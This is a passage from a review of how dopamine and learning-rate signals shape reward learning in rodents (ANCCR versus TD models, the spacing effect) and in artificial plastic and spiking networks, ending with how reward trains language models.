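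The two studies are harder to reconcile when dopamine falls below its usual level. In the mouse model, dopamine can only increase the learning rate above its basic level. In the rats, small offers pushed dopamine below its usual level, and the rats still learned from them, waiting longer before the next trial. If such dips slowed learning, the rats should have learned least from the most disappointing offers. Mah and colleagues also cite earlier work from their laboratory in which dopamine in this region affected how soon rats began the next trial. The signed error remains the simpler explanation in expert rats.

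Training could explain the difference. A new mouse has to learn what the tone means and how to respond, while an expert rat already knows the task and only has to keep track of the current block. Mah and colleagues suggest that these two kinds of learning may use dopamine differently. Trial spacing also differed, and it can itself affect how quickly animals learn. The mice waited about 25 seconds on average between trials, while the rats set their own pace.

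Researchers could combine the two lines of work by giving expert rats a small, natural-sized burst of dopamine after disappointing offers, which neither study did. The rats should wait even longer before the next trial if dopamine sets the learning rate, but start sooner if it adds a positive prediction error.

If dopamine does not speed up learning after a hidden change, another chemical probably does. Mah and colleagues favour serotonin, because earlier studies in mice found that the activity of serotonin neurons tracks unexpected uncertainty and that stimulating them can change the learning rate. Noradrenaline fits Yu and Dayan's proposal, but few noradrenaline axons reach the part of the brain where Mah and colleagues recorded. Neither candidate fits Doya's scheme, in which acetylcholine controls the learning rate and serotonin has a different role.

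### Dopamine and events without reward

All of these experiments involve learning about reward, but the account being tested also covers events that do not matter to the animal. Sensory preconditioning tests whether animals link such events. A rat first hears a tone followed by a clicking sound, with no food. Later, the clicking is paired with food. If the rat then looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have linked the two sounds before either was paired with food. *Preconditioned cues have no value* explains that the first phase produces no visible change in behaviour, so experimenters cannot tell what the rat has learned until the final test.

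Under the standard TD account, dopamine should contribute nothing in the first phase, because no reward is present or predicted. The review *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* notes that far fewer studies have questioned this assumption than have confirmed that dopamine resembles a TD error.

In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues combined sensory preconditioning with Kamin's blocking procedure. Rats first learned that one neutral cue came before a second. The researchers then presented a new cue together with the first. Because the first cue already predicted the second, the rats learned little about the new one. But when the researchers briefly activated dopamine neurons at the start of the second cue, the rats learned to connect the new cue with the second. After the second cue had been paired with food, these rats looked for food when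 they met the new cue. In another experiment, silencing dopamine neurons between two neutral cues prevented rats from learning the connection as they normally would. The objection that the stimulation was unnaturally strong does not apply to that result.

The findings partly fit the LessWrong reader's account, because dopamine helped the rats to link two neutral events, and the order of the events determined what they learned. But blocking also occurred between neutral cues, so pairing alone was again not enough for learning. The effect of the extra dopamine is as hard to interpret as in the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, since the dopamine could have added to a small error, multiplied it or strengthened a Hebbian connection.

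Rats given 48 preconditioning pairings of two neutral cues respond less in the final test than rats given the usual 12 or so. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* used this effect of overlearning to test two explanations of what dopamine does. If dopamine adds value to a cue, many pairings with dopamine stimulation should make rats look for food more. If it helps them learn the sequence, their responding should decline after fewer pairings. Dopamine did speed up overlearning, much as extra pairings would have. Of all the results on learning about neutral cues, this is the one in which dopamine most resembles a modifier of the learning rate.

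Earlier recordings connect the two phases of the procedure. Nasser and colleagues report that dopamine neurons respond to a cue never paired with reward if the rat can infer from another cue that reward is likely. The dopamine signal can therefore depend on associations between neutral events as well as help form them.

Dopamine may still be needed for such learning. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) gave rats a drug that blocks either D1 or D2 receptors, then paired two neutral cues with no reward or punishment present. They later paired one of those cues with a mild shock and measured fear of the other. Rats given either drug had learned the link between the neutral cues less well.

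## Time between rewards and the speed of learning, 2022 to 2026

Animals learn more from each trial when the trials are further apart, which psychologists call the spacing effect. Most of the learning rules described so far don't predict this effect, because the modeller sets the learning rate independently of the time between rewards. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco has proposed a rule in which the learning rate must depend on that time.

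### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, suggest that when a reward arrives, the animal searches its memory for what came before. Their model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It has four main quantities:

- The retrospective association measures how often the cue came before the reward, compared with what chance would produce.
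- The prospective association measures how often the reward follows the cue. The model calculates it from the retrospective association.
- The net contingency is a weighted sum of the two associations.
- The adjusted net contingency also allows for other cues that could explain the same reward. In the model, dopamine carries this quantity, which marks events whose causes are worth learning.

Leaving out the correction for chance, Bayes' rule converts one association into the other:

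P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 60 tones in an hour and gets six drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. Looking back from the rewards, the mouse would find a tone before 100% of them, but looking forward from the tones, it would find a reward after only 6/60, or 10%.

TD learning works in the other direction, from the cue to the reward, so each tone without sugar lowers the tone's value. In ANCCR, the retrospective association changes only when a reward comes. If the sugar stops, the association stays at 100%, but P(reward) falls towards 0, and so the forward prediction falls too. The mouse stops responding without forgetting the association, which would explain why extinguished responses can return so quickly.

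Simulations of ANCCR reproduce blocking, overexpectation and other classic results, so those results cannot be used to distinguish it from TD learning. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests for which they expected the two theories to predict different outcomes, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In one test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average. An unexpected reward should produce the largest possible TD error at first, which should then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

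In another test, mice received one cue, then a second cue, then sugar, and the researchers suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons between the second cue and the sugar. Their TD model predicted that the mice would learn nothing and that the first cue would come to reduce dopamine. But all the mice learned, and the first cue increased dopamine.

A TD model's predictions depend on how it divides time into states, and modellers can choose these states freely. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every choice of states, so their results are evidence against only the conventional versions of TD learning.

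### A tenth of the trials

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested the spacing effect in the same laboratory. Thirsty mice with their heads held still heard a quarter-second tone and received a drop of sugar water one second after it ended. The gap before the next tone averaged 60 seconds for 19 mice and 600 seconds for another 19. Sessions lasted about an hour, enough for 50 trials with the short gap or 6 with the long one.

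The researchers considered a mouse to have learned on the trial when it began to lick reliably between the tone and the sugar. This took an average of 94 trials with the short gap and 8.8 with the long one. A dopamine response to the tone appeared well before the licking in both cases, after 36 trials with the short gap and 3.6 with the long one, so both measures differed about tenfold between the gaps.

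Three more groups had gaps of 30, 300 and 3,600 seconds. The last column of the table converts trials into hours of training, counting 4.25 seconds for each trial and the time to drink.

| Average gap | Trials to learn | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 176 | 1.7 |
| 60 s | 94 | 1.7 |
| 300 s | 16.7 | 1.4 |
| 600 s | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 3,600 s | 3.6 | 3.6 |

As the time between rewards increased from 30 to 600 seconds, the number of trials mice needed to learn fell almost exactly in proportion, and the hours of training did not differ significantly. Nine out of ten pairings in the 60-second group apparently added nothing to learning. With one hour between rewards, the same proportionality predicted learning in 1.3 trials, but the mice needed 3.6 trials and more than twice as much training time as the other groups.

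The comparison between 60 and 600 seconds is the most reliable part of this result. The 30- and 300-second groups had only six mice each, and the average of 176 trials has a standard error of 36, so the training times in those groups could differ by more than the table shows.

The same pattern appeared with punishment. Freely moving mice heard a 15-second tone and got a mild foot shock two seconds after it ended. The shocks came about 45 seconds apart in one group and 135 seconds apart in the other. The mice with the longer interval learned to freeze at the tone after a third as many shocks. So whatever sets the learning rate here applies to both good and bad events, as the LessWrong reader had said of reward and surprise.

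### Time between rewards or time between cues

Mice with long gaps between rewards also get fewer rewards a day, hear fewer sounds and spend more time in the apparatus without reward. Burke and colleagues trained four groups to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the spacing itself.

| Training | Feature it tests | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s apart, but only six trials a day | Few rewards a day, with a night between sessions | Slow |
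| The same, then 55 minutes in the apparatus | Long periods there without reward | Slow |
| 600 s apart, with an unrewarded tone about every 60 s | Frequent sounds | Fast (9 trials) |
| 600 s apart, with two drops of chocolate milk in each gap | Frequent rewards of another kind | Fairly fast (12 trials) |

Mice that got chocolate milk as well as sugar water needed 12 trials to learn. They should have needed about 27 if every reward counted toward the time between rewards, or 8.5 if only sugar water did. This suggests that mice track different rewards largely separately, with some overlap between the two sweet liquids.

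In all these groups sugar followed every rewarded tone, so the time between rewards was also the time between those tones. To separate the two, the researchers kept the 60-second gap but gave sugar after only half of the tones, chosen at random. This doubled the time between rewards and left the time between tones unchanged. The mice needed 45 rewards to learn, close to the 44 expected if the time between rewards sets the learning rate, and far fewer than the roughly 91 expected if the time between tones sets it.

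Mice that got sugar after only half of the tones heard 87 tones before they learned, about as many as the mice that got sugar every time. Two of the ten mice in the half-reward group never licked reliably after the tone, although their dopamine began to respond to it.

When only 10% of the tones brought sugar, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards. In the 600-second group, where rewards were about as far apart, the median was four. Licking fits the rule less well. It began after a median of 16 rewards in the 10% condition, compared with 8 in the 600-second group and 89 in the 60-second group.

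### How ANCCR derives the learning rate

ANCCR continuously updates its estimates of the base rates P(reward) and P(cue), but updates the retrospective association only when a reward arrives. Combining these estimates with Bayes' rule gives a sensible answer only if they cover the same period. For example, an association measured over the last hour should not be combined with a reward rate measured over the last minute, because the world may have changed during that hour.

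Let M be the retrospective association. At each reward the model applies

M ← (1 − α)M + αE

where α is the learning rate and E is the cue's eligibility trace, which is near 1 if the cue has just occurred and near 0 if it hasn't. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old estimate. The base rates follow the same kind of rule but update at every short time step dt, with a tiny learning rate α₀. Over the interval between two rewards (IRI), they keep a fraction (1 − α₀)^(IRI/dt) of their old value. For both estimates to forget at the same speed, these fractions must be equal, so

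α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(IRI/dt)

When the learning rates are small, this is close to α₀ × IRI/dt, which is proportional to the time between rewards.

Suppose the formula gives α = 0.01 for rewards 60 seconds apart. It then gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, for rewards 600 seconds apart. In 100 minutes, a mouse with the short interval gets 100 rewards. If the cue comes before every reward, M rises from 0 to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63. A mouse with the long interval gets ten rewards, but its M also reaches 0.63. The formula gives the same total for any interval that divides evenly into the 100 minutes, so it alone does not explain why mice with an hour between trials were slower than predicted.

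The update is the same as ΔM = α(E − M). If a reward comes without the cue, E is near 0 and the association weakens. The time between rewards therefore sets the size of the change, and what came before the reward sets its direction. This is closer to the LessWrong reader's account than TD learning is, because the animal mainly records which events go together and the timing of rewards changes how fast it learns. But the rule still contains a signed error, E − M, so it is not a plain Hebbian rule with an adjustable learning rate.

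### Whether the result disproves trial-based learning

Burke and colleagues say they disprove a basic assumption of most dopamine-based models, that more pairings in a fixed time produce more learning. The evidence supports them for this task, with gaps between 30 and 600 seconds. The Rescorla-Wagner rule with a fixed learning rate is clearly wrong here, because it predicts that learning takes the same number of trials at every gap. Any TD model that has a fixed learning rate and ignores what happens between trials is also clearly wrong here.

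A TD model that does represent the gap can produce some spacing effect. When rewards are frequent, the gap comes to predict reward, so the tone adds less to the prediction and its TD error is smaller. Burke and colleagues simulated a TD model of this kind, in which each event starts a series of overlapping internal signals that spread out over time. They tried many settings, but none matched the proportional effect. Also, if this explanation were right, the extra 55 minutes without reward in the apparatus should have lowered the value of the surroundings and sped up learning, but the mice still learned slowly.

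The simplest way to repair the TD model is to let its learning rate vary with the IRI. Burke and colleagues gave the same model a learning rate of 1 − e^(−k × IRI), where k is a constant, and compared the models on a score where lower is better. Unmodified TD scored 445.5, the repaired version 352.7 and ANCCR 347.2. On the researchers' measure, the difference between the last two favours ANCCR by about 16 to 1. The repaired model still needed more training time at longer gaps, and it mispredicted the final size of the dopamine response to the tone.

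The researchers tested the repair with only six values of k and kept the other settings that had suited the unmodified model, so a full search might narrow the difference. Their stronger objection is that the repair is ad hoc. TD learning updates at every moment, so nothing in the theory explains why the learning rate should follow the time between rewards, or why sugar water and chocolate milk should have separate rates.

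The Kalman filter may explain why a longer gap between rewards raises the learning rate. If the world may change, an animal becomes less certain the longer it goes without new information, so a higher learning rate makes sense. But once the filter has settled, its learning rate grows roughly with the square root of the gap when the rate is small. A gap ten times as long would raise the rate about threefold, which would explain a spacing effect but not the one that Burke and colleagues found.

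Trials could also remain the unit of learning if mice mentally replay each one during the gap, since longer gaps would allow more replays. Burke and colleagues reply that frequent unrewarded tones should then have competed for replay and slowed learning, but the tones did not slow it. Replay that favours rewarded trials would avoid this objection, but the researchers point out that it would then be much like ANCCR.

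Another finding from the same study is harder for standard TD models to explain. In these models, the dip in dopamine when expected sugar doesn't arrive should develop along with the response to the tone. In the mice that got sugar half the time, the response to the tone appeared after 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip appeared only after 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a TD model could fit this result if it learned the timing of the reward later than the association.

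Overall, the experiment rules out a fixed learning rate much more convincingly than it rules out a signed prediction error.

### Extra rewards with and without warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested ANCCR with a different experiment. Mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time and odour B brought none. Some trials were blank, with neither odour nor water. The researchers then split the mice into three groups. The first continued as before. The second also got water, without any cue, on 75% of the blank trials. The third got the same extra water, but after a new odour, C.

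The extra water weakened the link between odour A and reward equally in both groups, as measured by the difference between the probability of water with odour A and without it. This difference fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Yet only the mice that received the extra water without warning licked less at odour A. Their dopamine response to odour A also fell much more than that of the group with odour C.

TD learning can explain this by what the mice expect just before a trial. No water has arrived when odour A comes on, so the TD error is γV(next) − V(now). Suppose odour A raises the discounted prediction to 0.6 in all three groups. The values before the odour are illustrative.

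| Extra water | Prediction before odour A | TD error at odour A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Without warning | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After odour C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Unannounced water raises the value of the wait because it could arrive at any moment. Water announced by odour C raises it less, because the odour has to come first, so the water is still some seconds away.

A TD model fitted well only with a suitable representation of the gap between trials. The best representation had two states, an early one just after a trial and a late one just before the next, and the mouse grew steadily more confident that it had reached the late state. The licking supports this model. After odour B, mice in the group with unannounced water stopped licking, then gradually started again as the next trial approached.

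Modellers had designed those two states by hand, so critics could object that TD learning can be made to fit any result. Qian and colleagues therefore trained artificial networks of up to 50 units on the same odours and rewards, using only the TD error. The networks reproduced the main results and developed similar states without having them built in.

ANCCR failed with all 21,000 combinations of settings that Qian and colleagues tried. It predicted nearly the same response in the two groups with extra water, because it compares cues with average event rates and those rates were similar. But their experiment did not test how the number of trials to learn depends on the time between rewards. They acknowledge that TD models with fixed settings lack ANCCR's ability to adapt to different timescales, and suggest that flexible settings might improve TD models too. Burke and colleagues did not try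 the two-state model or the trained networks on their own data, so nobody has yet shown that one TD model can explain both experiments.

### Forgetting a cue in its absence

Namboodiri's laboratory replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), arguing that mice treat two odours that lead to the same water as partly the same cue. Water after odour C would then help to preserve the association with odour A, while unannounced water would weaken it. This is plausible, since the mice in Qian's experiment learned about odour C quickly. But the published ANCCR model did not include such generalisation, so its defenders have also had to add an assumption to fit the data.

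Their new experiments test a more distinctive prediction. If the association changes only at rewards, a mouse should forget a cue when rewards come without it. Mice first learned that tones A and B each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped responding to it. Another group heard tone A without sugar, but with rewarded trials of tone B mixed in. Next, neither tone brought sugar for a period, and then each brought it half the time again.

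The first group responded to tone A again within a few trials. The second relearned it about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. A third group heard only unrewarded tone A for five days, then had sessions with only tone B and its rewards. They were also slow to relearn tone A, even though it was absent from the later sessions. This is hard to explain with a model that changes a cue's value only when the cue is present. The trained networks that Qian and colleagues favour did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

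The researchers then suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B. These mice relearned tone A quickly, so the suppression had apparently protected the memory. If so, a dopamine burst at a reward normally allows an association with an absent cue to weaken. A rate modifier would have this effect in ANCCR, where the cue's absence sets the direction of the change and dopamine determines whether it happens.

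Alternatively, the mice may have experienced tone B as unrewarded too, because the suppression pushed dopamine below its baseline. Their training would then have resembled that of the first group, which also kept its memory. One model in which animals infer hidden contexts did not predict the result, but Jeong and colleagues say in their 2026 study that this failure may come from details of how the modellers built it.

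### A circuit that computes a TD error

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), working in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, asked in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* how dopamine neurons could calculate a TD error. They replaced the reward with a laser that activated dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. One odour usually came before the laser and another never did.

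Over days of training, dopamine release began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the laser did not follow. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Neurons with D1 receptors in the same region also began to respond more to the first odour. Their activity lasted through the wait, as a prediction of reward should, and they did not respond directly to the dopamine. Neurons with D2 receptors did not change in this way.

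The researchers then activated D1 neurons directly in mice that had not had this training, using seven patterns of light. If the prediction V jumps from 0 to 1, stays there and then returns to 0, with γ = 0.9 and no reward, the TD error is 0.9 at the jump, −0.1 at each step while V stays at 1, and −1 when it falls. Dopamine followed this shape, rising when steady stimulation began, settling somewhat below baseline while it continued, and dipping when it stopped.

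The small negative value in the middle distinguishes a TD error from a simple measure of change, which would be 0 while V is constant. Campbell and colleagues used the size of this value relative to the other responses to estimate that γ is about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for roughly half as much as an immediate one. They suggest that the balance between excitation and delayed inhibition in the circuit sets this discount, whereas Doya had proposed that serotonin sets it.

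In a further experiment with a natural reward, the researchers trained mice to expect water after an odour, then used a drug to silence the part of the nucleus accumbens they had stimulated. The dopamine response to the odour fell and the response to expected water rose sharply, while the response to unexpected water did not increase. This is what should happen if the region supplies the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract.

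These results are strong evidence that the brain can compute a TD-like error with simple wiring. They are weaker evidence about how the receiving synapses use that error, since the D1 neurons' stronger response to the odour would fit either a positive error or a gate on Hebbian strengthening. The experiments did not vary the time between rewards, so they neither explain nor contradict the scaling that Burke and colleagues found.

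In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a news article for The Transmitter, Mesa (2026) quoted Namboodiri as saying that the finding does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the values of the current and previous states. He accepted that the study identifies D1 neurons and dopamine neurons as the basis of this calculation. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, who was not involved in the study, noted that the researchers had measured facial movements and had not yet shown that the stimulation changes an animal's choices. Uchida said his group was "not claiming that all reward learning is totally dependent on TD learning", or even on dopamine, and that other brain areas probably contribute.

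## Reward-modulated learning in artificial networks, 2018 to 2026

### Training a network to be plastic

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, and their weights stay fixed once training ends. Synapses, however, keep changing throughout an animal's life. In *Differentiable plasticity*, Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018) at Uber's AI laboratory gave every connection in a network a part that follows a Hebbian rule while the network runs, and used gradient descent to set how much that part counts.

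The effective weight of a connection in their networks is

w + αH

where w is an ordinary fixed weight, H is a trace of the two neurons' recent joint activity, and α is the plasticity of that connection. In the simplest version, the trace changes at every step according to

H ← (1 − η)H + ηxy

H starts at 0 in each episode, a single attempt at a task. Within an episode, only the neurons' activity and H change. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusts w and α for each connection and one η for the whole network.

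Suppose w = 0.2 and η = 0.1, and both neurons have an activity of 1 for ten steps, so that H rises to 0.65. If α = 0.5, the effective weight rises to 0.53. If α = 0, it stays at 0.2, and if α = −0.5, it falls to −0.13. The same joint activity can therefore strengthen one connection and weaken another, depending on the α each acquired in training.

Miconi and colleagues first tested the method on memory. They showed a plastic network five random patterns of 1,000 bits, three times each, then gave it one of the patterns with half the bits missing. After about 200 training episodes, the network filled in new patterns with fewer than 1% of the bits wrong. They could not get a non-plastic network to do this, so they compared the two types on an easier version, with two patterns of 50 bits. The plastic network needed 51 neurons and 2,000 episodes to solve it. A long short-term memory network (LSTM),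 a standard design for handling sequences, needed 2,050 neurons and about 500,000 episodes, and its solution was still imperfect.

The pattern-completion task favours Hebbian networks, because people had been designing them by hand for that purpose since 1982. But gradient descent found a working design without hand design, and the method also worked on photographs with one half blanked out. Plastic networks were also better than a non-plastic equivalent at finding rewards in a maze.

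The memory task involved no reward, so within an episode these networks learned by association alone, which is how the LessWrong reader thought brains mostly learn. However, thousands of earlier error-driven corrections had set the plasticity of each connection, each with a sign and size calculated for that connection. Miconi and colleagues compare this outer stage to evolution, which has tuned the plasticity of real synapses over millions of years.

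### Backpropamine

To give a network control over what it stores, Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, work they first presented in 2019, added an extra output, M, that controls how the traces change:

H ← clip(H + Mxy)

The clip keeps H between −1 and 1. M replaces the learning rate η, and the researchers introduce it to control the rate of plastic change. But in their reward tasks M can take any value between −1 and 1, and a negative M lowers the trace when both neurons are active, so M is a signed teaching signal.

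In a second version, M multiplies an eligibility trace, as in the three-factor rules for synapses. Miconi and colleagues compare positive and negative values of M to rises and dips in dopamine.

M is not the reward. In their first reward task, the network saw two cues in succession, drawn from a set of four, and had to respond 1 if the pair included a target cue and 0 if it did not. A correct response earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The target changed from episode to episode, so the network had to discover it from the rewards in about 15 trials. Reward affected learning in two places:

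- Within an episode, the last reward was one of the network's 24 inputs. The network computed M from its inputs and its internal activity, and M changed the traces.
- Between episodes, an actor-critic algorithm used the rewards to adjust the fixed weights and plasticities, including those that produce M.

Training therefore maximises the total reward, while M is the reinforcement signal within an episode. The researchers did not program M to equal the reward or a prediction error. When they plotted it over several trials, it responded to reward in a complex way that depended on timing.

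Over ten runs, networks with either version of M learned the cue task, while plastic networks without M and non-plastic networks failed. In a second task, the network had to find an invisible reward in a small maze and was moved to a random square each time it succeeded. Networks with M collected more reward than plastic networks without it. These comparisons show that control over plasticity helped, but they don't separate the benefit of changing its rate from that of reversing its direction. Separating the two would require a comparison with an M that cannot go below 0.

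In the third task, which involved no reward, LSTMs learned to predict the next word in a standard collection of about 929,000 words of English text. Those with modulated plasticity did better than ordinary LSTMs with the same number of adjustable parameters, which ranged up to 24.2 million. A signal modelled on dopamine was useful here only for controlling what the network stored.

The approach remains specialised. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *NeuroPlastic* that researchers have mostly evaluated it on small recurrent networks, in tasks that require a network to learn how to learn or to keep learning without forgetting. The engineered systems of 2026 use a third factor in several different ways, and the most informative are those whose designers removed or scrambled that factor to see what it contributed.

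### When a label already sets the direction

Some researchers want to avoid backpropagation, partly because many chips that imitate spiking neurons cannot send errors backwards through a network. In *Building Supervision into Hebbian Plasticity through Spike Agreement*, S, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) trained a small spiking network to classify images without backpropagation. The network had a hidden layer of 256 neurons between its inputs and outputs, and one output neuron for each class.

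The output layer learns from a signed error. For a picture of a 7, the output neuron for 7 should fire at every moment and the other nine should stay silent, and the rule corrects any difference. The hidden layer has no such targets. Instead, the rule measures how well each hidden neuron's firing agrees with that of the correct output neuron:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

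Suppose a hidden neuron fires in 20 of 50 time steps and the correct output neuron in 25. By chance, they would both fire or both be silent in half of the steps. If they agree in 35 steps, κ = (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, and the hidden neuron's active inputs strengthen. If they agree in only 15, κ = −0.4, and those inputs weaken. The label determines which output neuron the rule compares with the hidden neuron, so it helps set the direction of learning without reward.

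The researchers could also multiply the hidden-layer update by a reward factor. They tried three versions and compared the rule with STDP multiplied by the same factor. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits when each pixel drives one input neuron. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Reward factor | Spike agreement | STDP, short trace | STDP, long trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 86.4% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
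| +1 if the answer is right, −1 if wrong | 86.5% | 43.9% | 62.8% |
| Margin between the right class and its best rival | 86.4% | 54.0% | 34.9% |

Reward made almost no difference to the accuracy of the spike-agreement rule, but without reward, STDP performed at or barely above chance. Both networks trained their output layers with the same kind of labelled error, so unrewarded STDP must have changed the hidden layer in ways that destroyed information the output layer needed. S and colleagues found that the accuracy of unrewarded STDP peaked early and then declined, which is consistent with the drift that affects Hebbian rules without a suitable signal. The reward factor that improved STDP's accuracy could be negative, so it could reverse the direction of weight changes as well as alter their rate.

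The lack of any effect on spike agreement is a little suspicious. When the answer is wrong, a factor of −1 reverses an update whose direction the label has already set, which ought to do some harm. The hidden layer's learning may contribute little, with performance depending mostly on the output layer. Freezing the hidden layer at its random starting weights would test this.

Reward had a larger effect on some harder images, but it did not always help. With one setting of the rule, the right-or-wrong factor raised accuracy on small colour photographs from 26.8% to 29.9%, but lowered it on images of lung tissue from 69.3% to 61.4%. The digit results also come from a single random starting point, and the STDP baseline is weak. Tang and Xie's comparison of methods, also from 2026, lists reward-modulated STDP at 88 to 90% on the same digits. The difference between the rules may therefore depend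 heavily on this particular network. The contrast within each column is still informative, because it shows that a reward factor added little on the digits once the local rule contained the label.

### Two modifiers that cannot change the sign

*Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) builds networks from oscillators, units that each produce a steady rhythm. Each connection has an eligibility trace that rises when its two units are in step and can become negative when they are out of step. A global signal then turns the trace into a change in the connection's weight.

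In one experiment, this signal marked progress in prediction. The program averaged the prediction error over a window of time and compared it with the average for the previous window. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, a fall from 0.50 to 0.42 would trigger a positive pulse. If the error rose, the program sent nothing. The pulse could never be negative, so it changed only the rate of learning, and the trace determined whether each connection strengthened or weakened.

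To test whether timing mattered, Trappe delivered the same number and size of pulses at random times. This is a better control than removing the pulses, which would also have reduced the total change the network received. The network's performance improved by 87.2% with the real timing, but the benefit collapsed with shuffled timing. A rate modifier can thus be essential to learning even though it carries no information about direction, because it determines which moments the network learns from.

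The result comes from the one configuration that met all of the study's criteria. In that configuration, a local error also influenced what entered the traces, so the pulses did not have to make plain Hebbian learning useful on their own. In a related experiment on this small system, removing a gate that allowed learning only when an input was surprising raised the error by 6.6%. Removing the eligibility traces, which record which connections had been active, raised it by 569% and reduced the number of patterns the network could recall from four to none.

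The NeuroPlastic optimiser of Jiang and colleagues is an even clearer case of a rate modifier, and it uses no reward. Backpropagation first calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the proposed change to each weight. The optimiser then multiplies each proposed change by a positive number, which alters its size but not its direction. This number depends on the gradient's current size, its recent average size, and how consistent its direction has been. In the experiments on digits and pictures of clothing, the number could vary only between 0.9 and 1.1, so a proposed change of −0.020 could become anything from −0.018 to −0.022.

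Jiang and colleagues compared the full optimiser with a version that used only the current size of the gradient. The full optimiser improved accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points on the digits and 0.6 on the clothing, averaged over three runs. On colour photographs, with the same settings, it did about 0.1 points worse, and well-tuned standard optimisers also beat it. Small gains are to be expected from a modifier limited to 10% either way. More elaborate scaling may add very little when backpropagation already supplies a good learning signal.

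### Why one broadcast number is not enough

When every unit in a network learns from the same reward, as in Williams's networks, learning slows as the network grows.

Suppose a network has N units, and each fires independently half of the time. Each unit that fires adds 1 to the reward, so every unit ought to fire more. The average reward is N/2. Using that as the baseline, and leaving out the learning rate, the REINFORCE update for a unit with an input of 1 is

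(r − N/2)(y − 0.5)

A unit's own effect on this product is always 0.25. If it fires, it raises the reward by 0.5 above its average contribution, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it stays silent, both factors are −0.5, so the product is again 0.25. The other units add a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25 × √(N − 1).

| Units in the network | Effect of the unit itself | Noise from the others | Trials for the average noise to fall to 0.25 |
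|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 10,001 | 0.25 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.25 | 250 | 1,000,000 |

In the network of 101 units, suppose one unit fires but only 45 of the others do, instead of the average 50. The reward is 46, which is 4.5 below average, so the unit's update is −4.5 × 0.5 = −2.25. The unit becomes less likely to fire although its firing raised the reward. Over many trials these mistakes cancel out, but the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the size of the network. Making the reward larger doesn't help, because it magnifies the noise as much as the unit's own effect.

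Backpropagation avoids this noise by calculating how much the output would change per small change in each unit's activity. In the example, this value is 1 for every unit, whatever the other units did on that trial, and one backward pass through the network calculates it for all of them. This requires information about every connection between a unit and the output, and a way to calculate how the score depends on the output. A brain that is rewarded with juice has no obvious way to get either.

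Engineers who avoid backpropagation usually broadcast a signal that carries more information than reward. Tang and Xie (2026), in *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation*, trained a network of 10,240 spiking neurons in three layers to recognise handwritten digits. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, the teaching signal is positive for the output "1" and negative for the output "7". A right-or-wrong reward would indicate only that the answer was wrong, and the network would have to find the correct one among the other nine.

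Fixed random connections carry this error back to the hidden layers. The method averages the error over each layer to give a single number at any moment, then uses more random connections to convert that number into a separate signal for each neuron. Each signal lies between −1 and 1 and multiplies a trace of joint firing that is never negative. This third factor therefore sets the direction of every change in the hidden layers, as a signed teaching signal would, although Tang and Xie describe it as gating plasticity.

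Their best network reached 97.12% accuracy, which they compare with 85 to 90% for spiking networks whose recurrent connections do not learn. This comparison does not show how much the broadcast signal contributed, because the connections to the output neurons learn separately, from an individual error for each class, and the network's size may also have helped. The researchers varied the number and reach of the connections but did not test the network with the third factor switched off. A control with the same 10,240 neurons, in which only the output connections learn, would help measure the signal's contribution.

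### One reward for a whole answer

Companies train language models with billions of weights on rewards that can be as simple as one number per answer. Learning scales poorly when that number is only broadcast to every weight. Language model training typically multiplies it by a gradient, calculated by backpropagation, that measures how each weight affects the probability of the answer.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random. Because only the choice of tokens is random, and not the activity of each unit, backpropagation can calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the probability of the tokens drawn. Williams called this quantity the weight's eligibility, and the reward multiplies it. Weights deep inside the model therefore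 receive changes of different signs and sizes, although the reward is the same for all of them.

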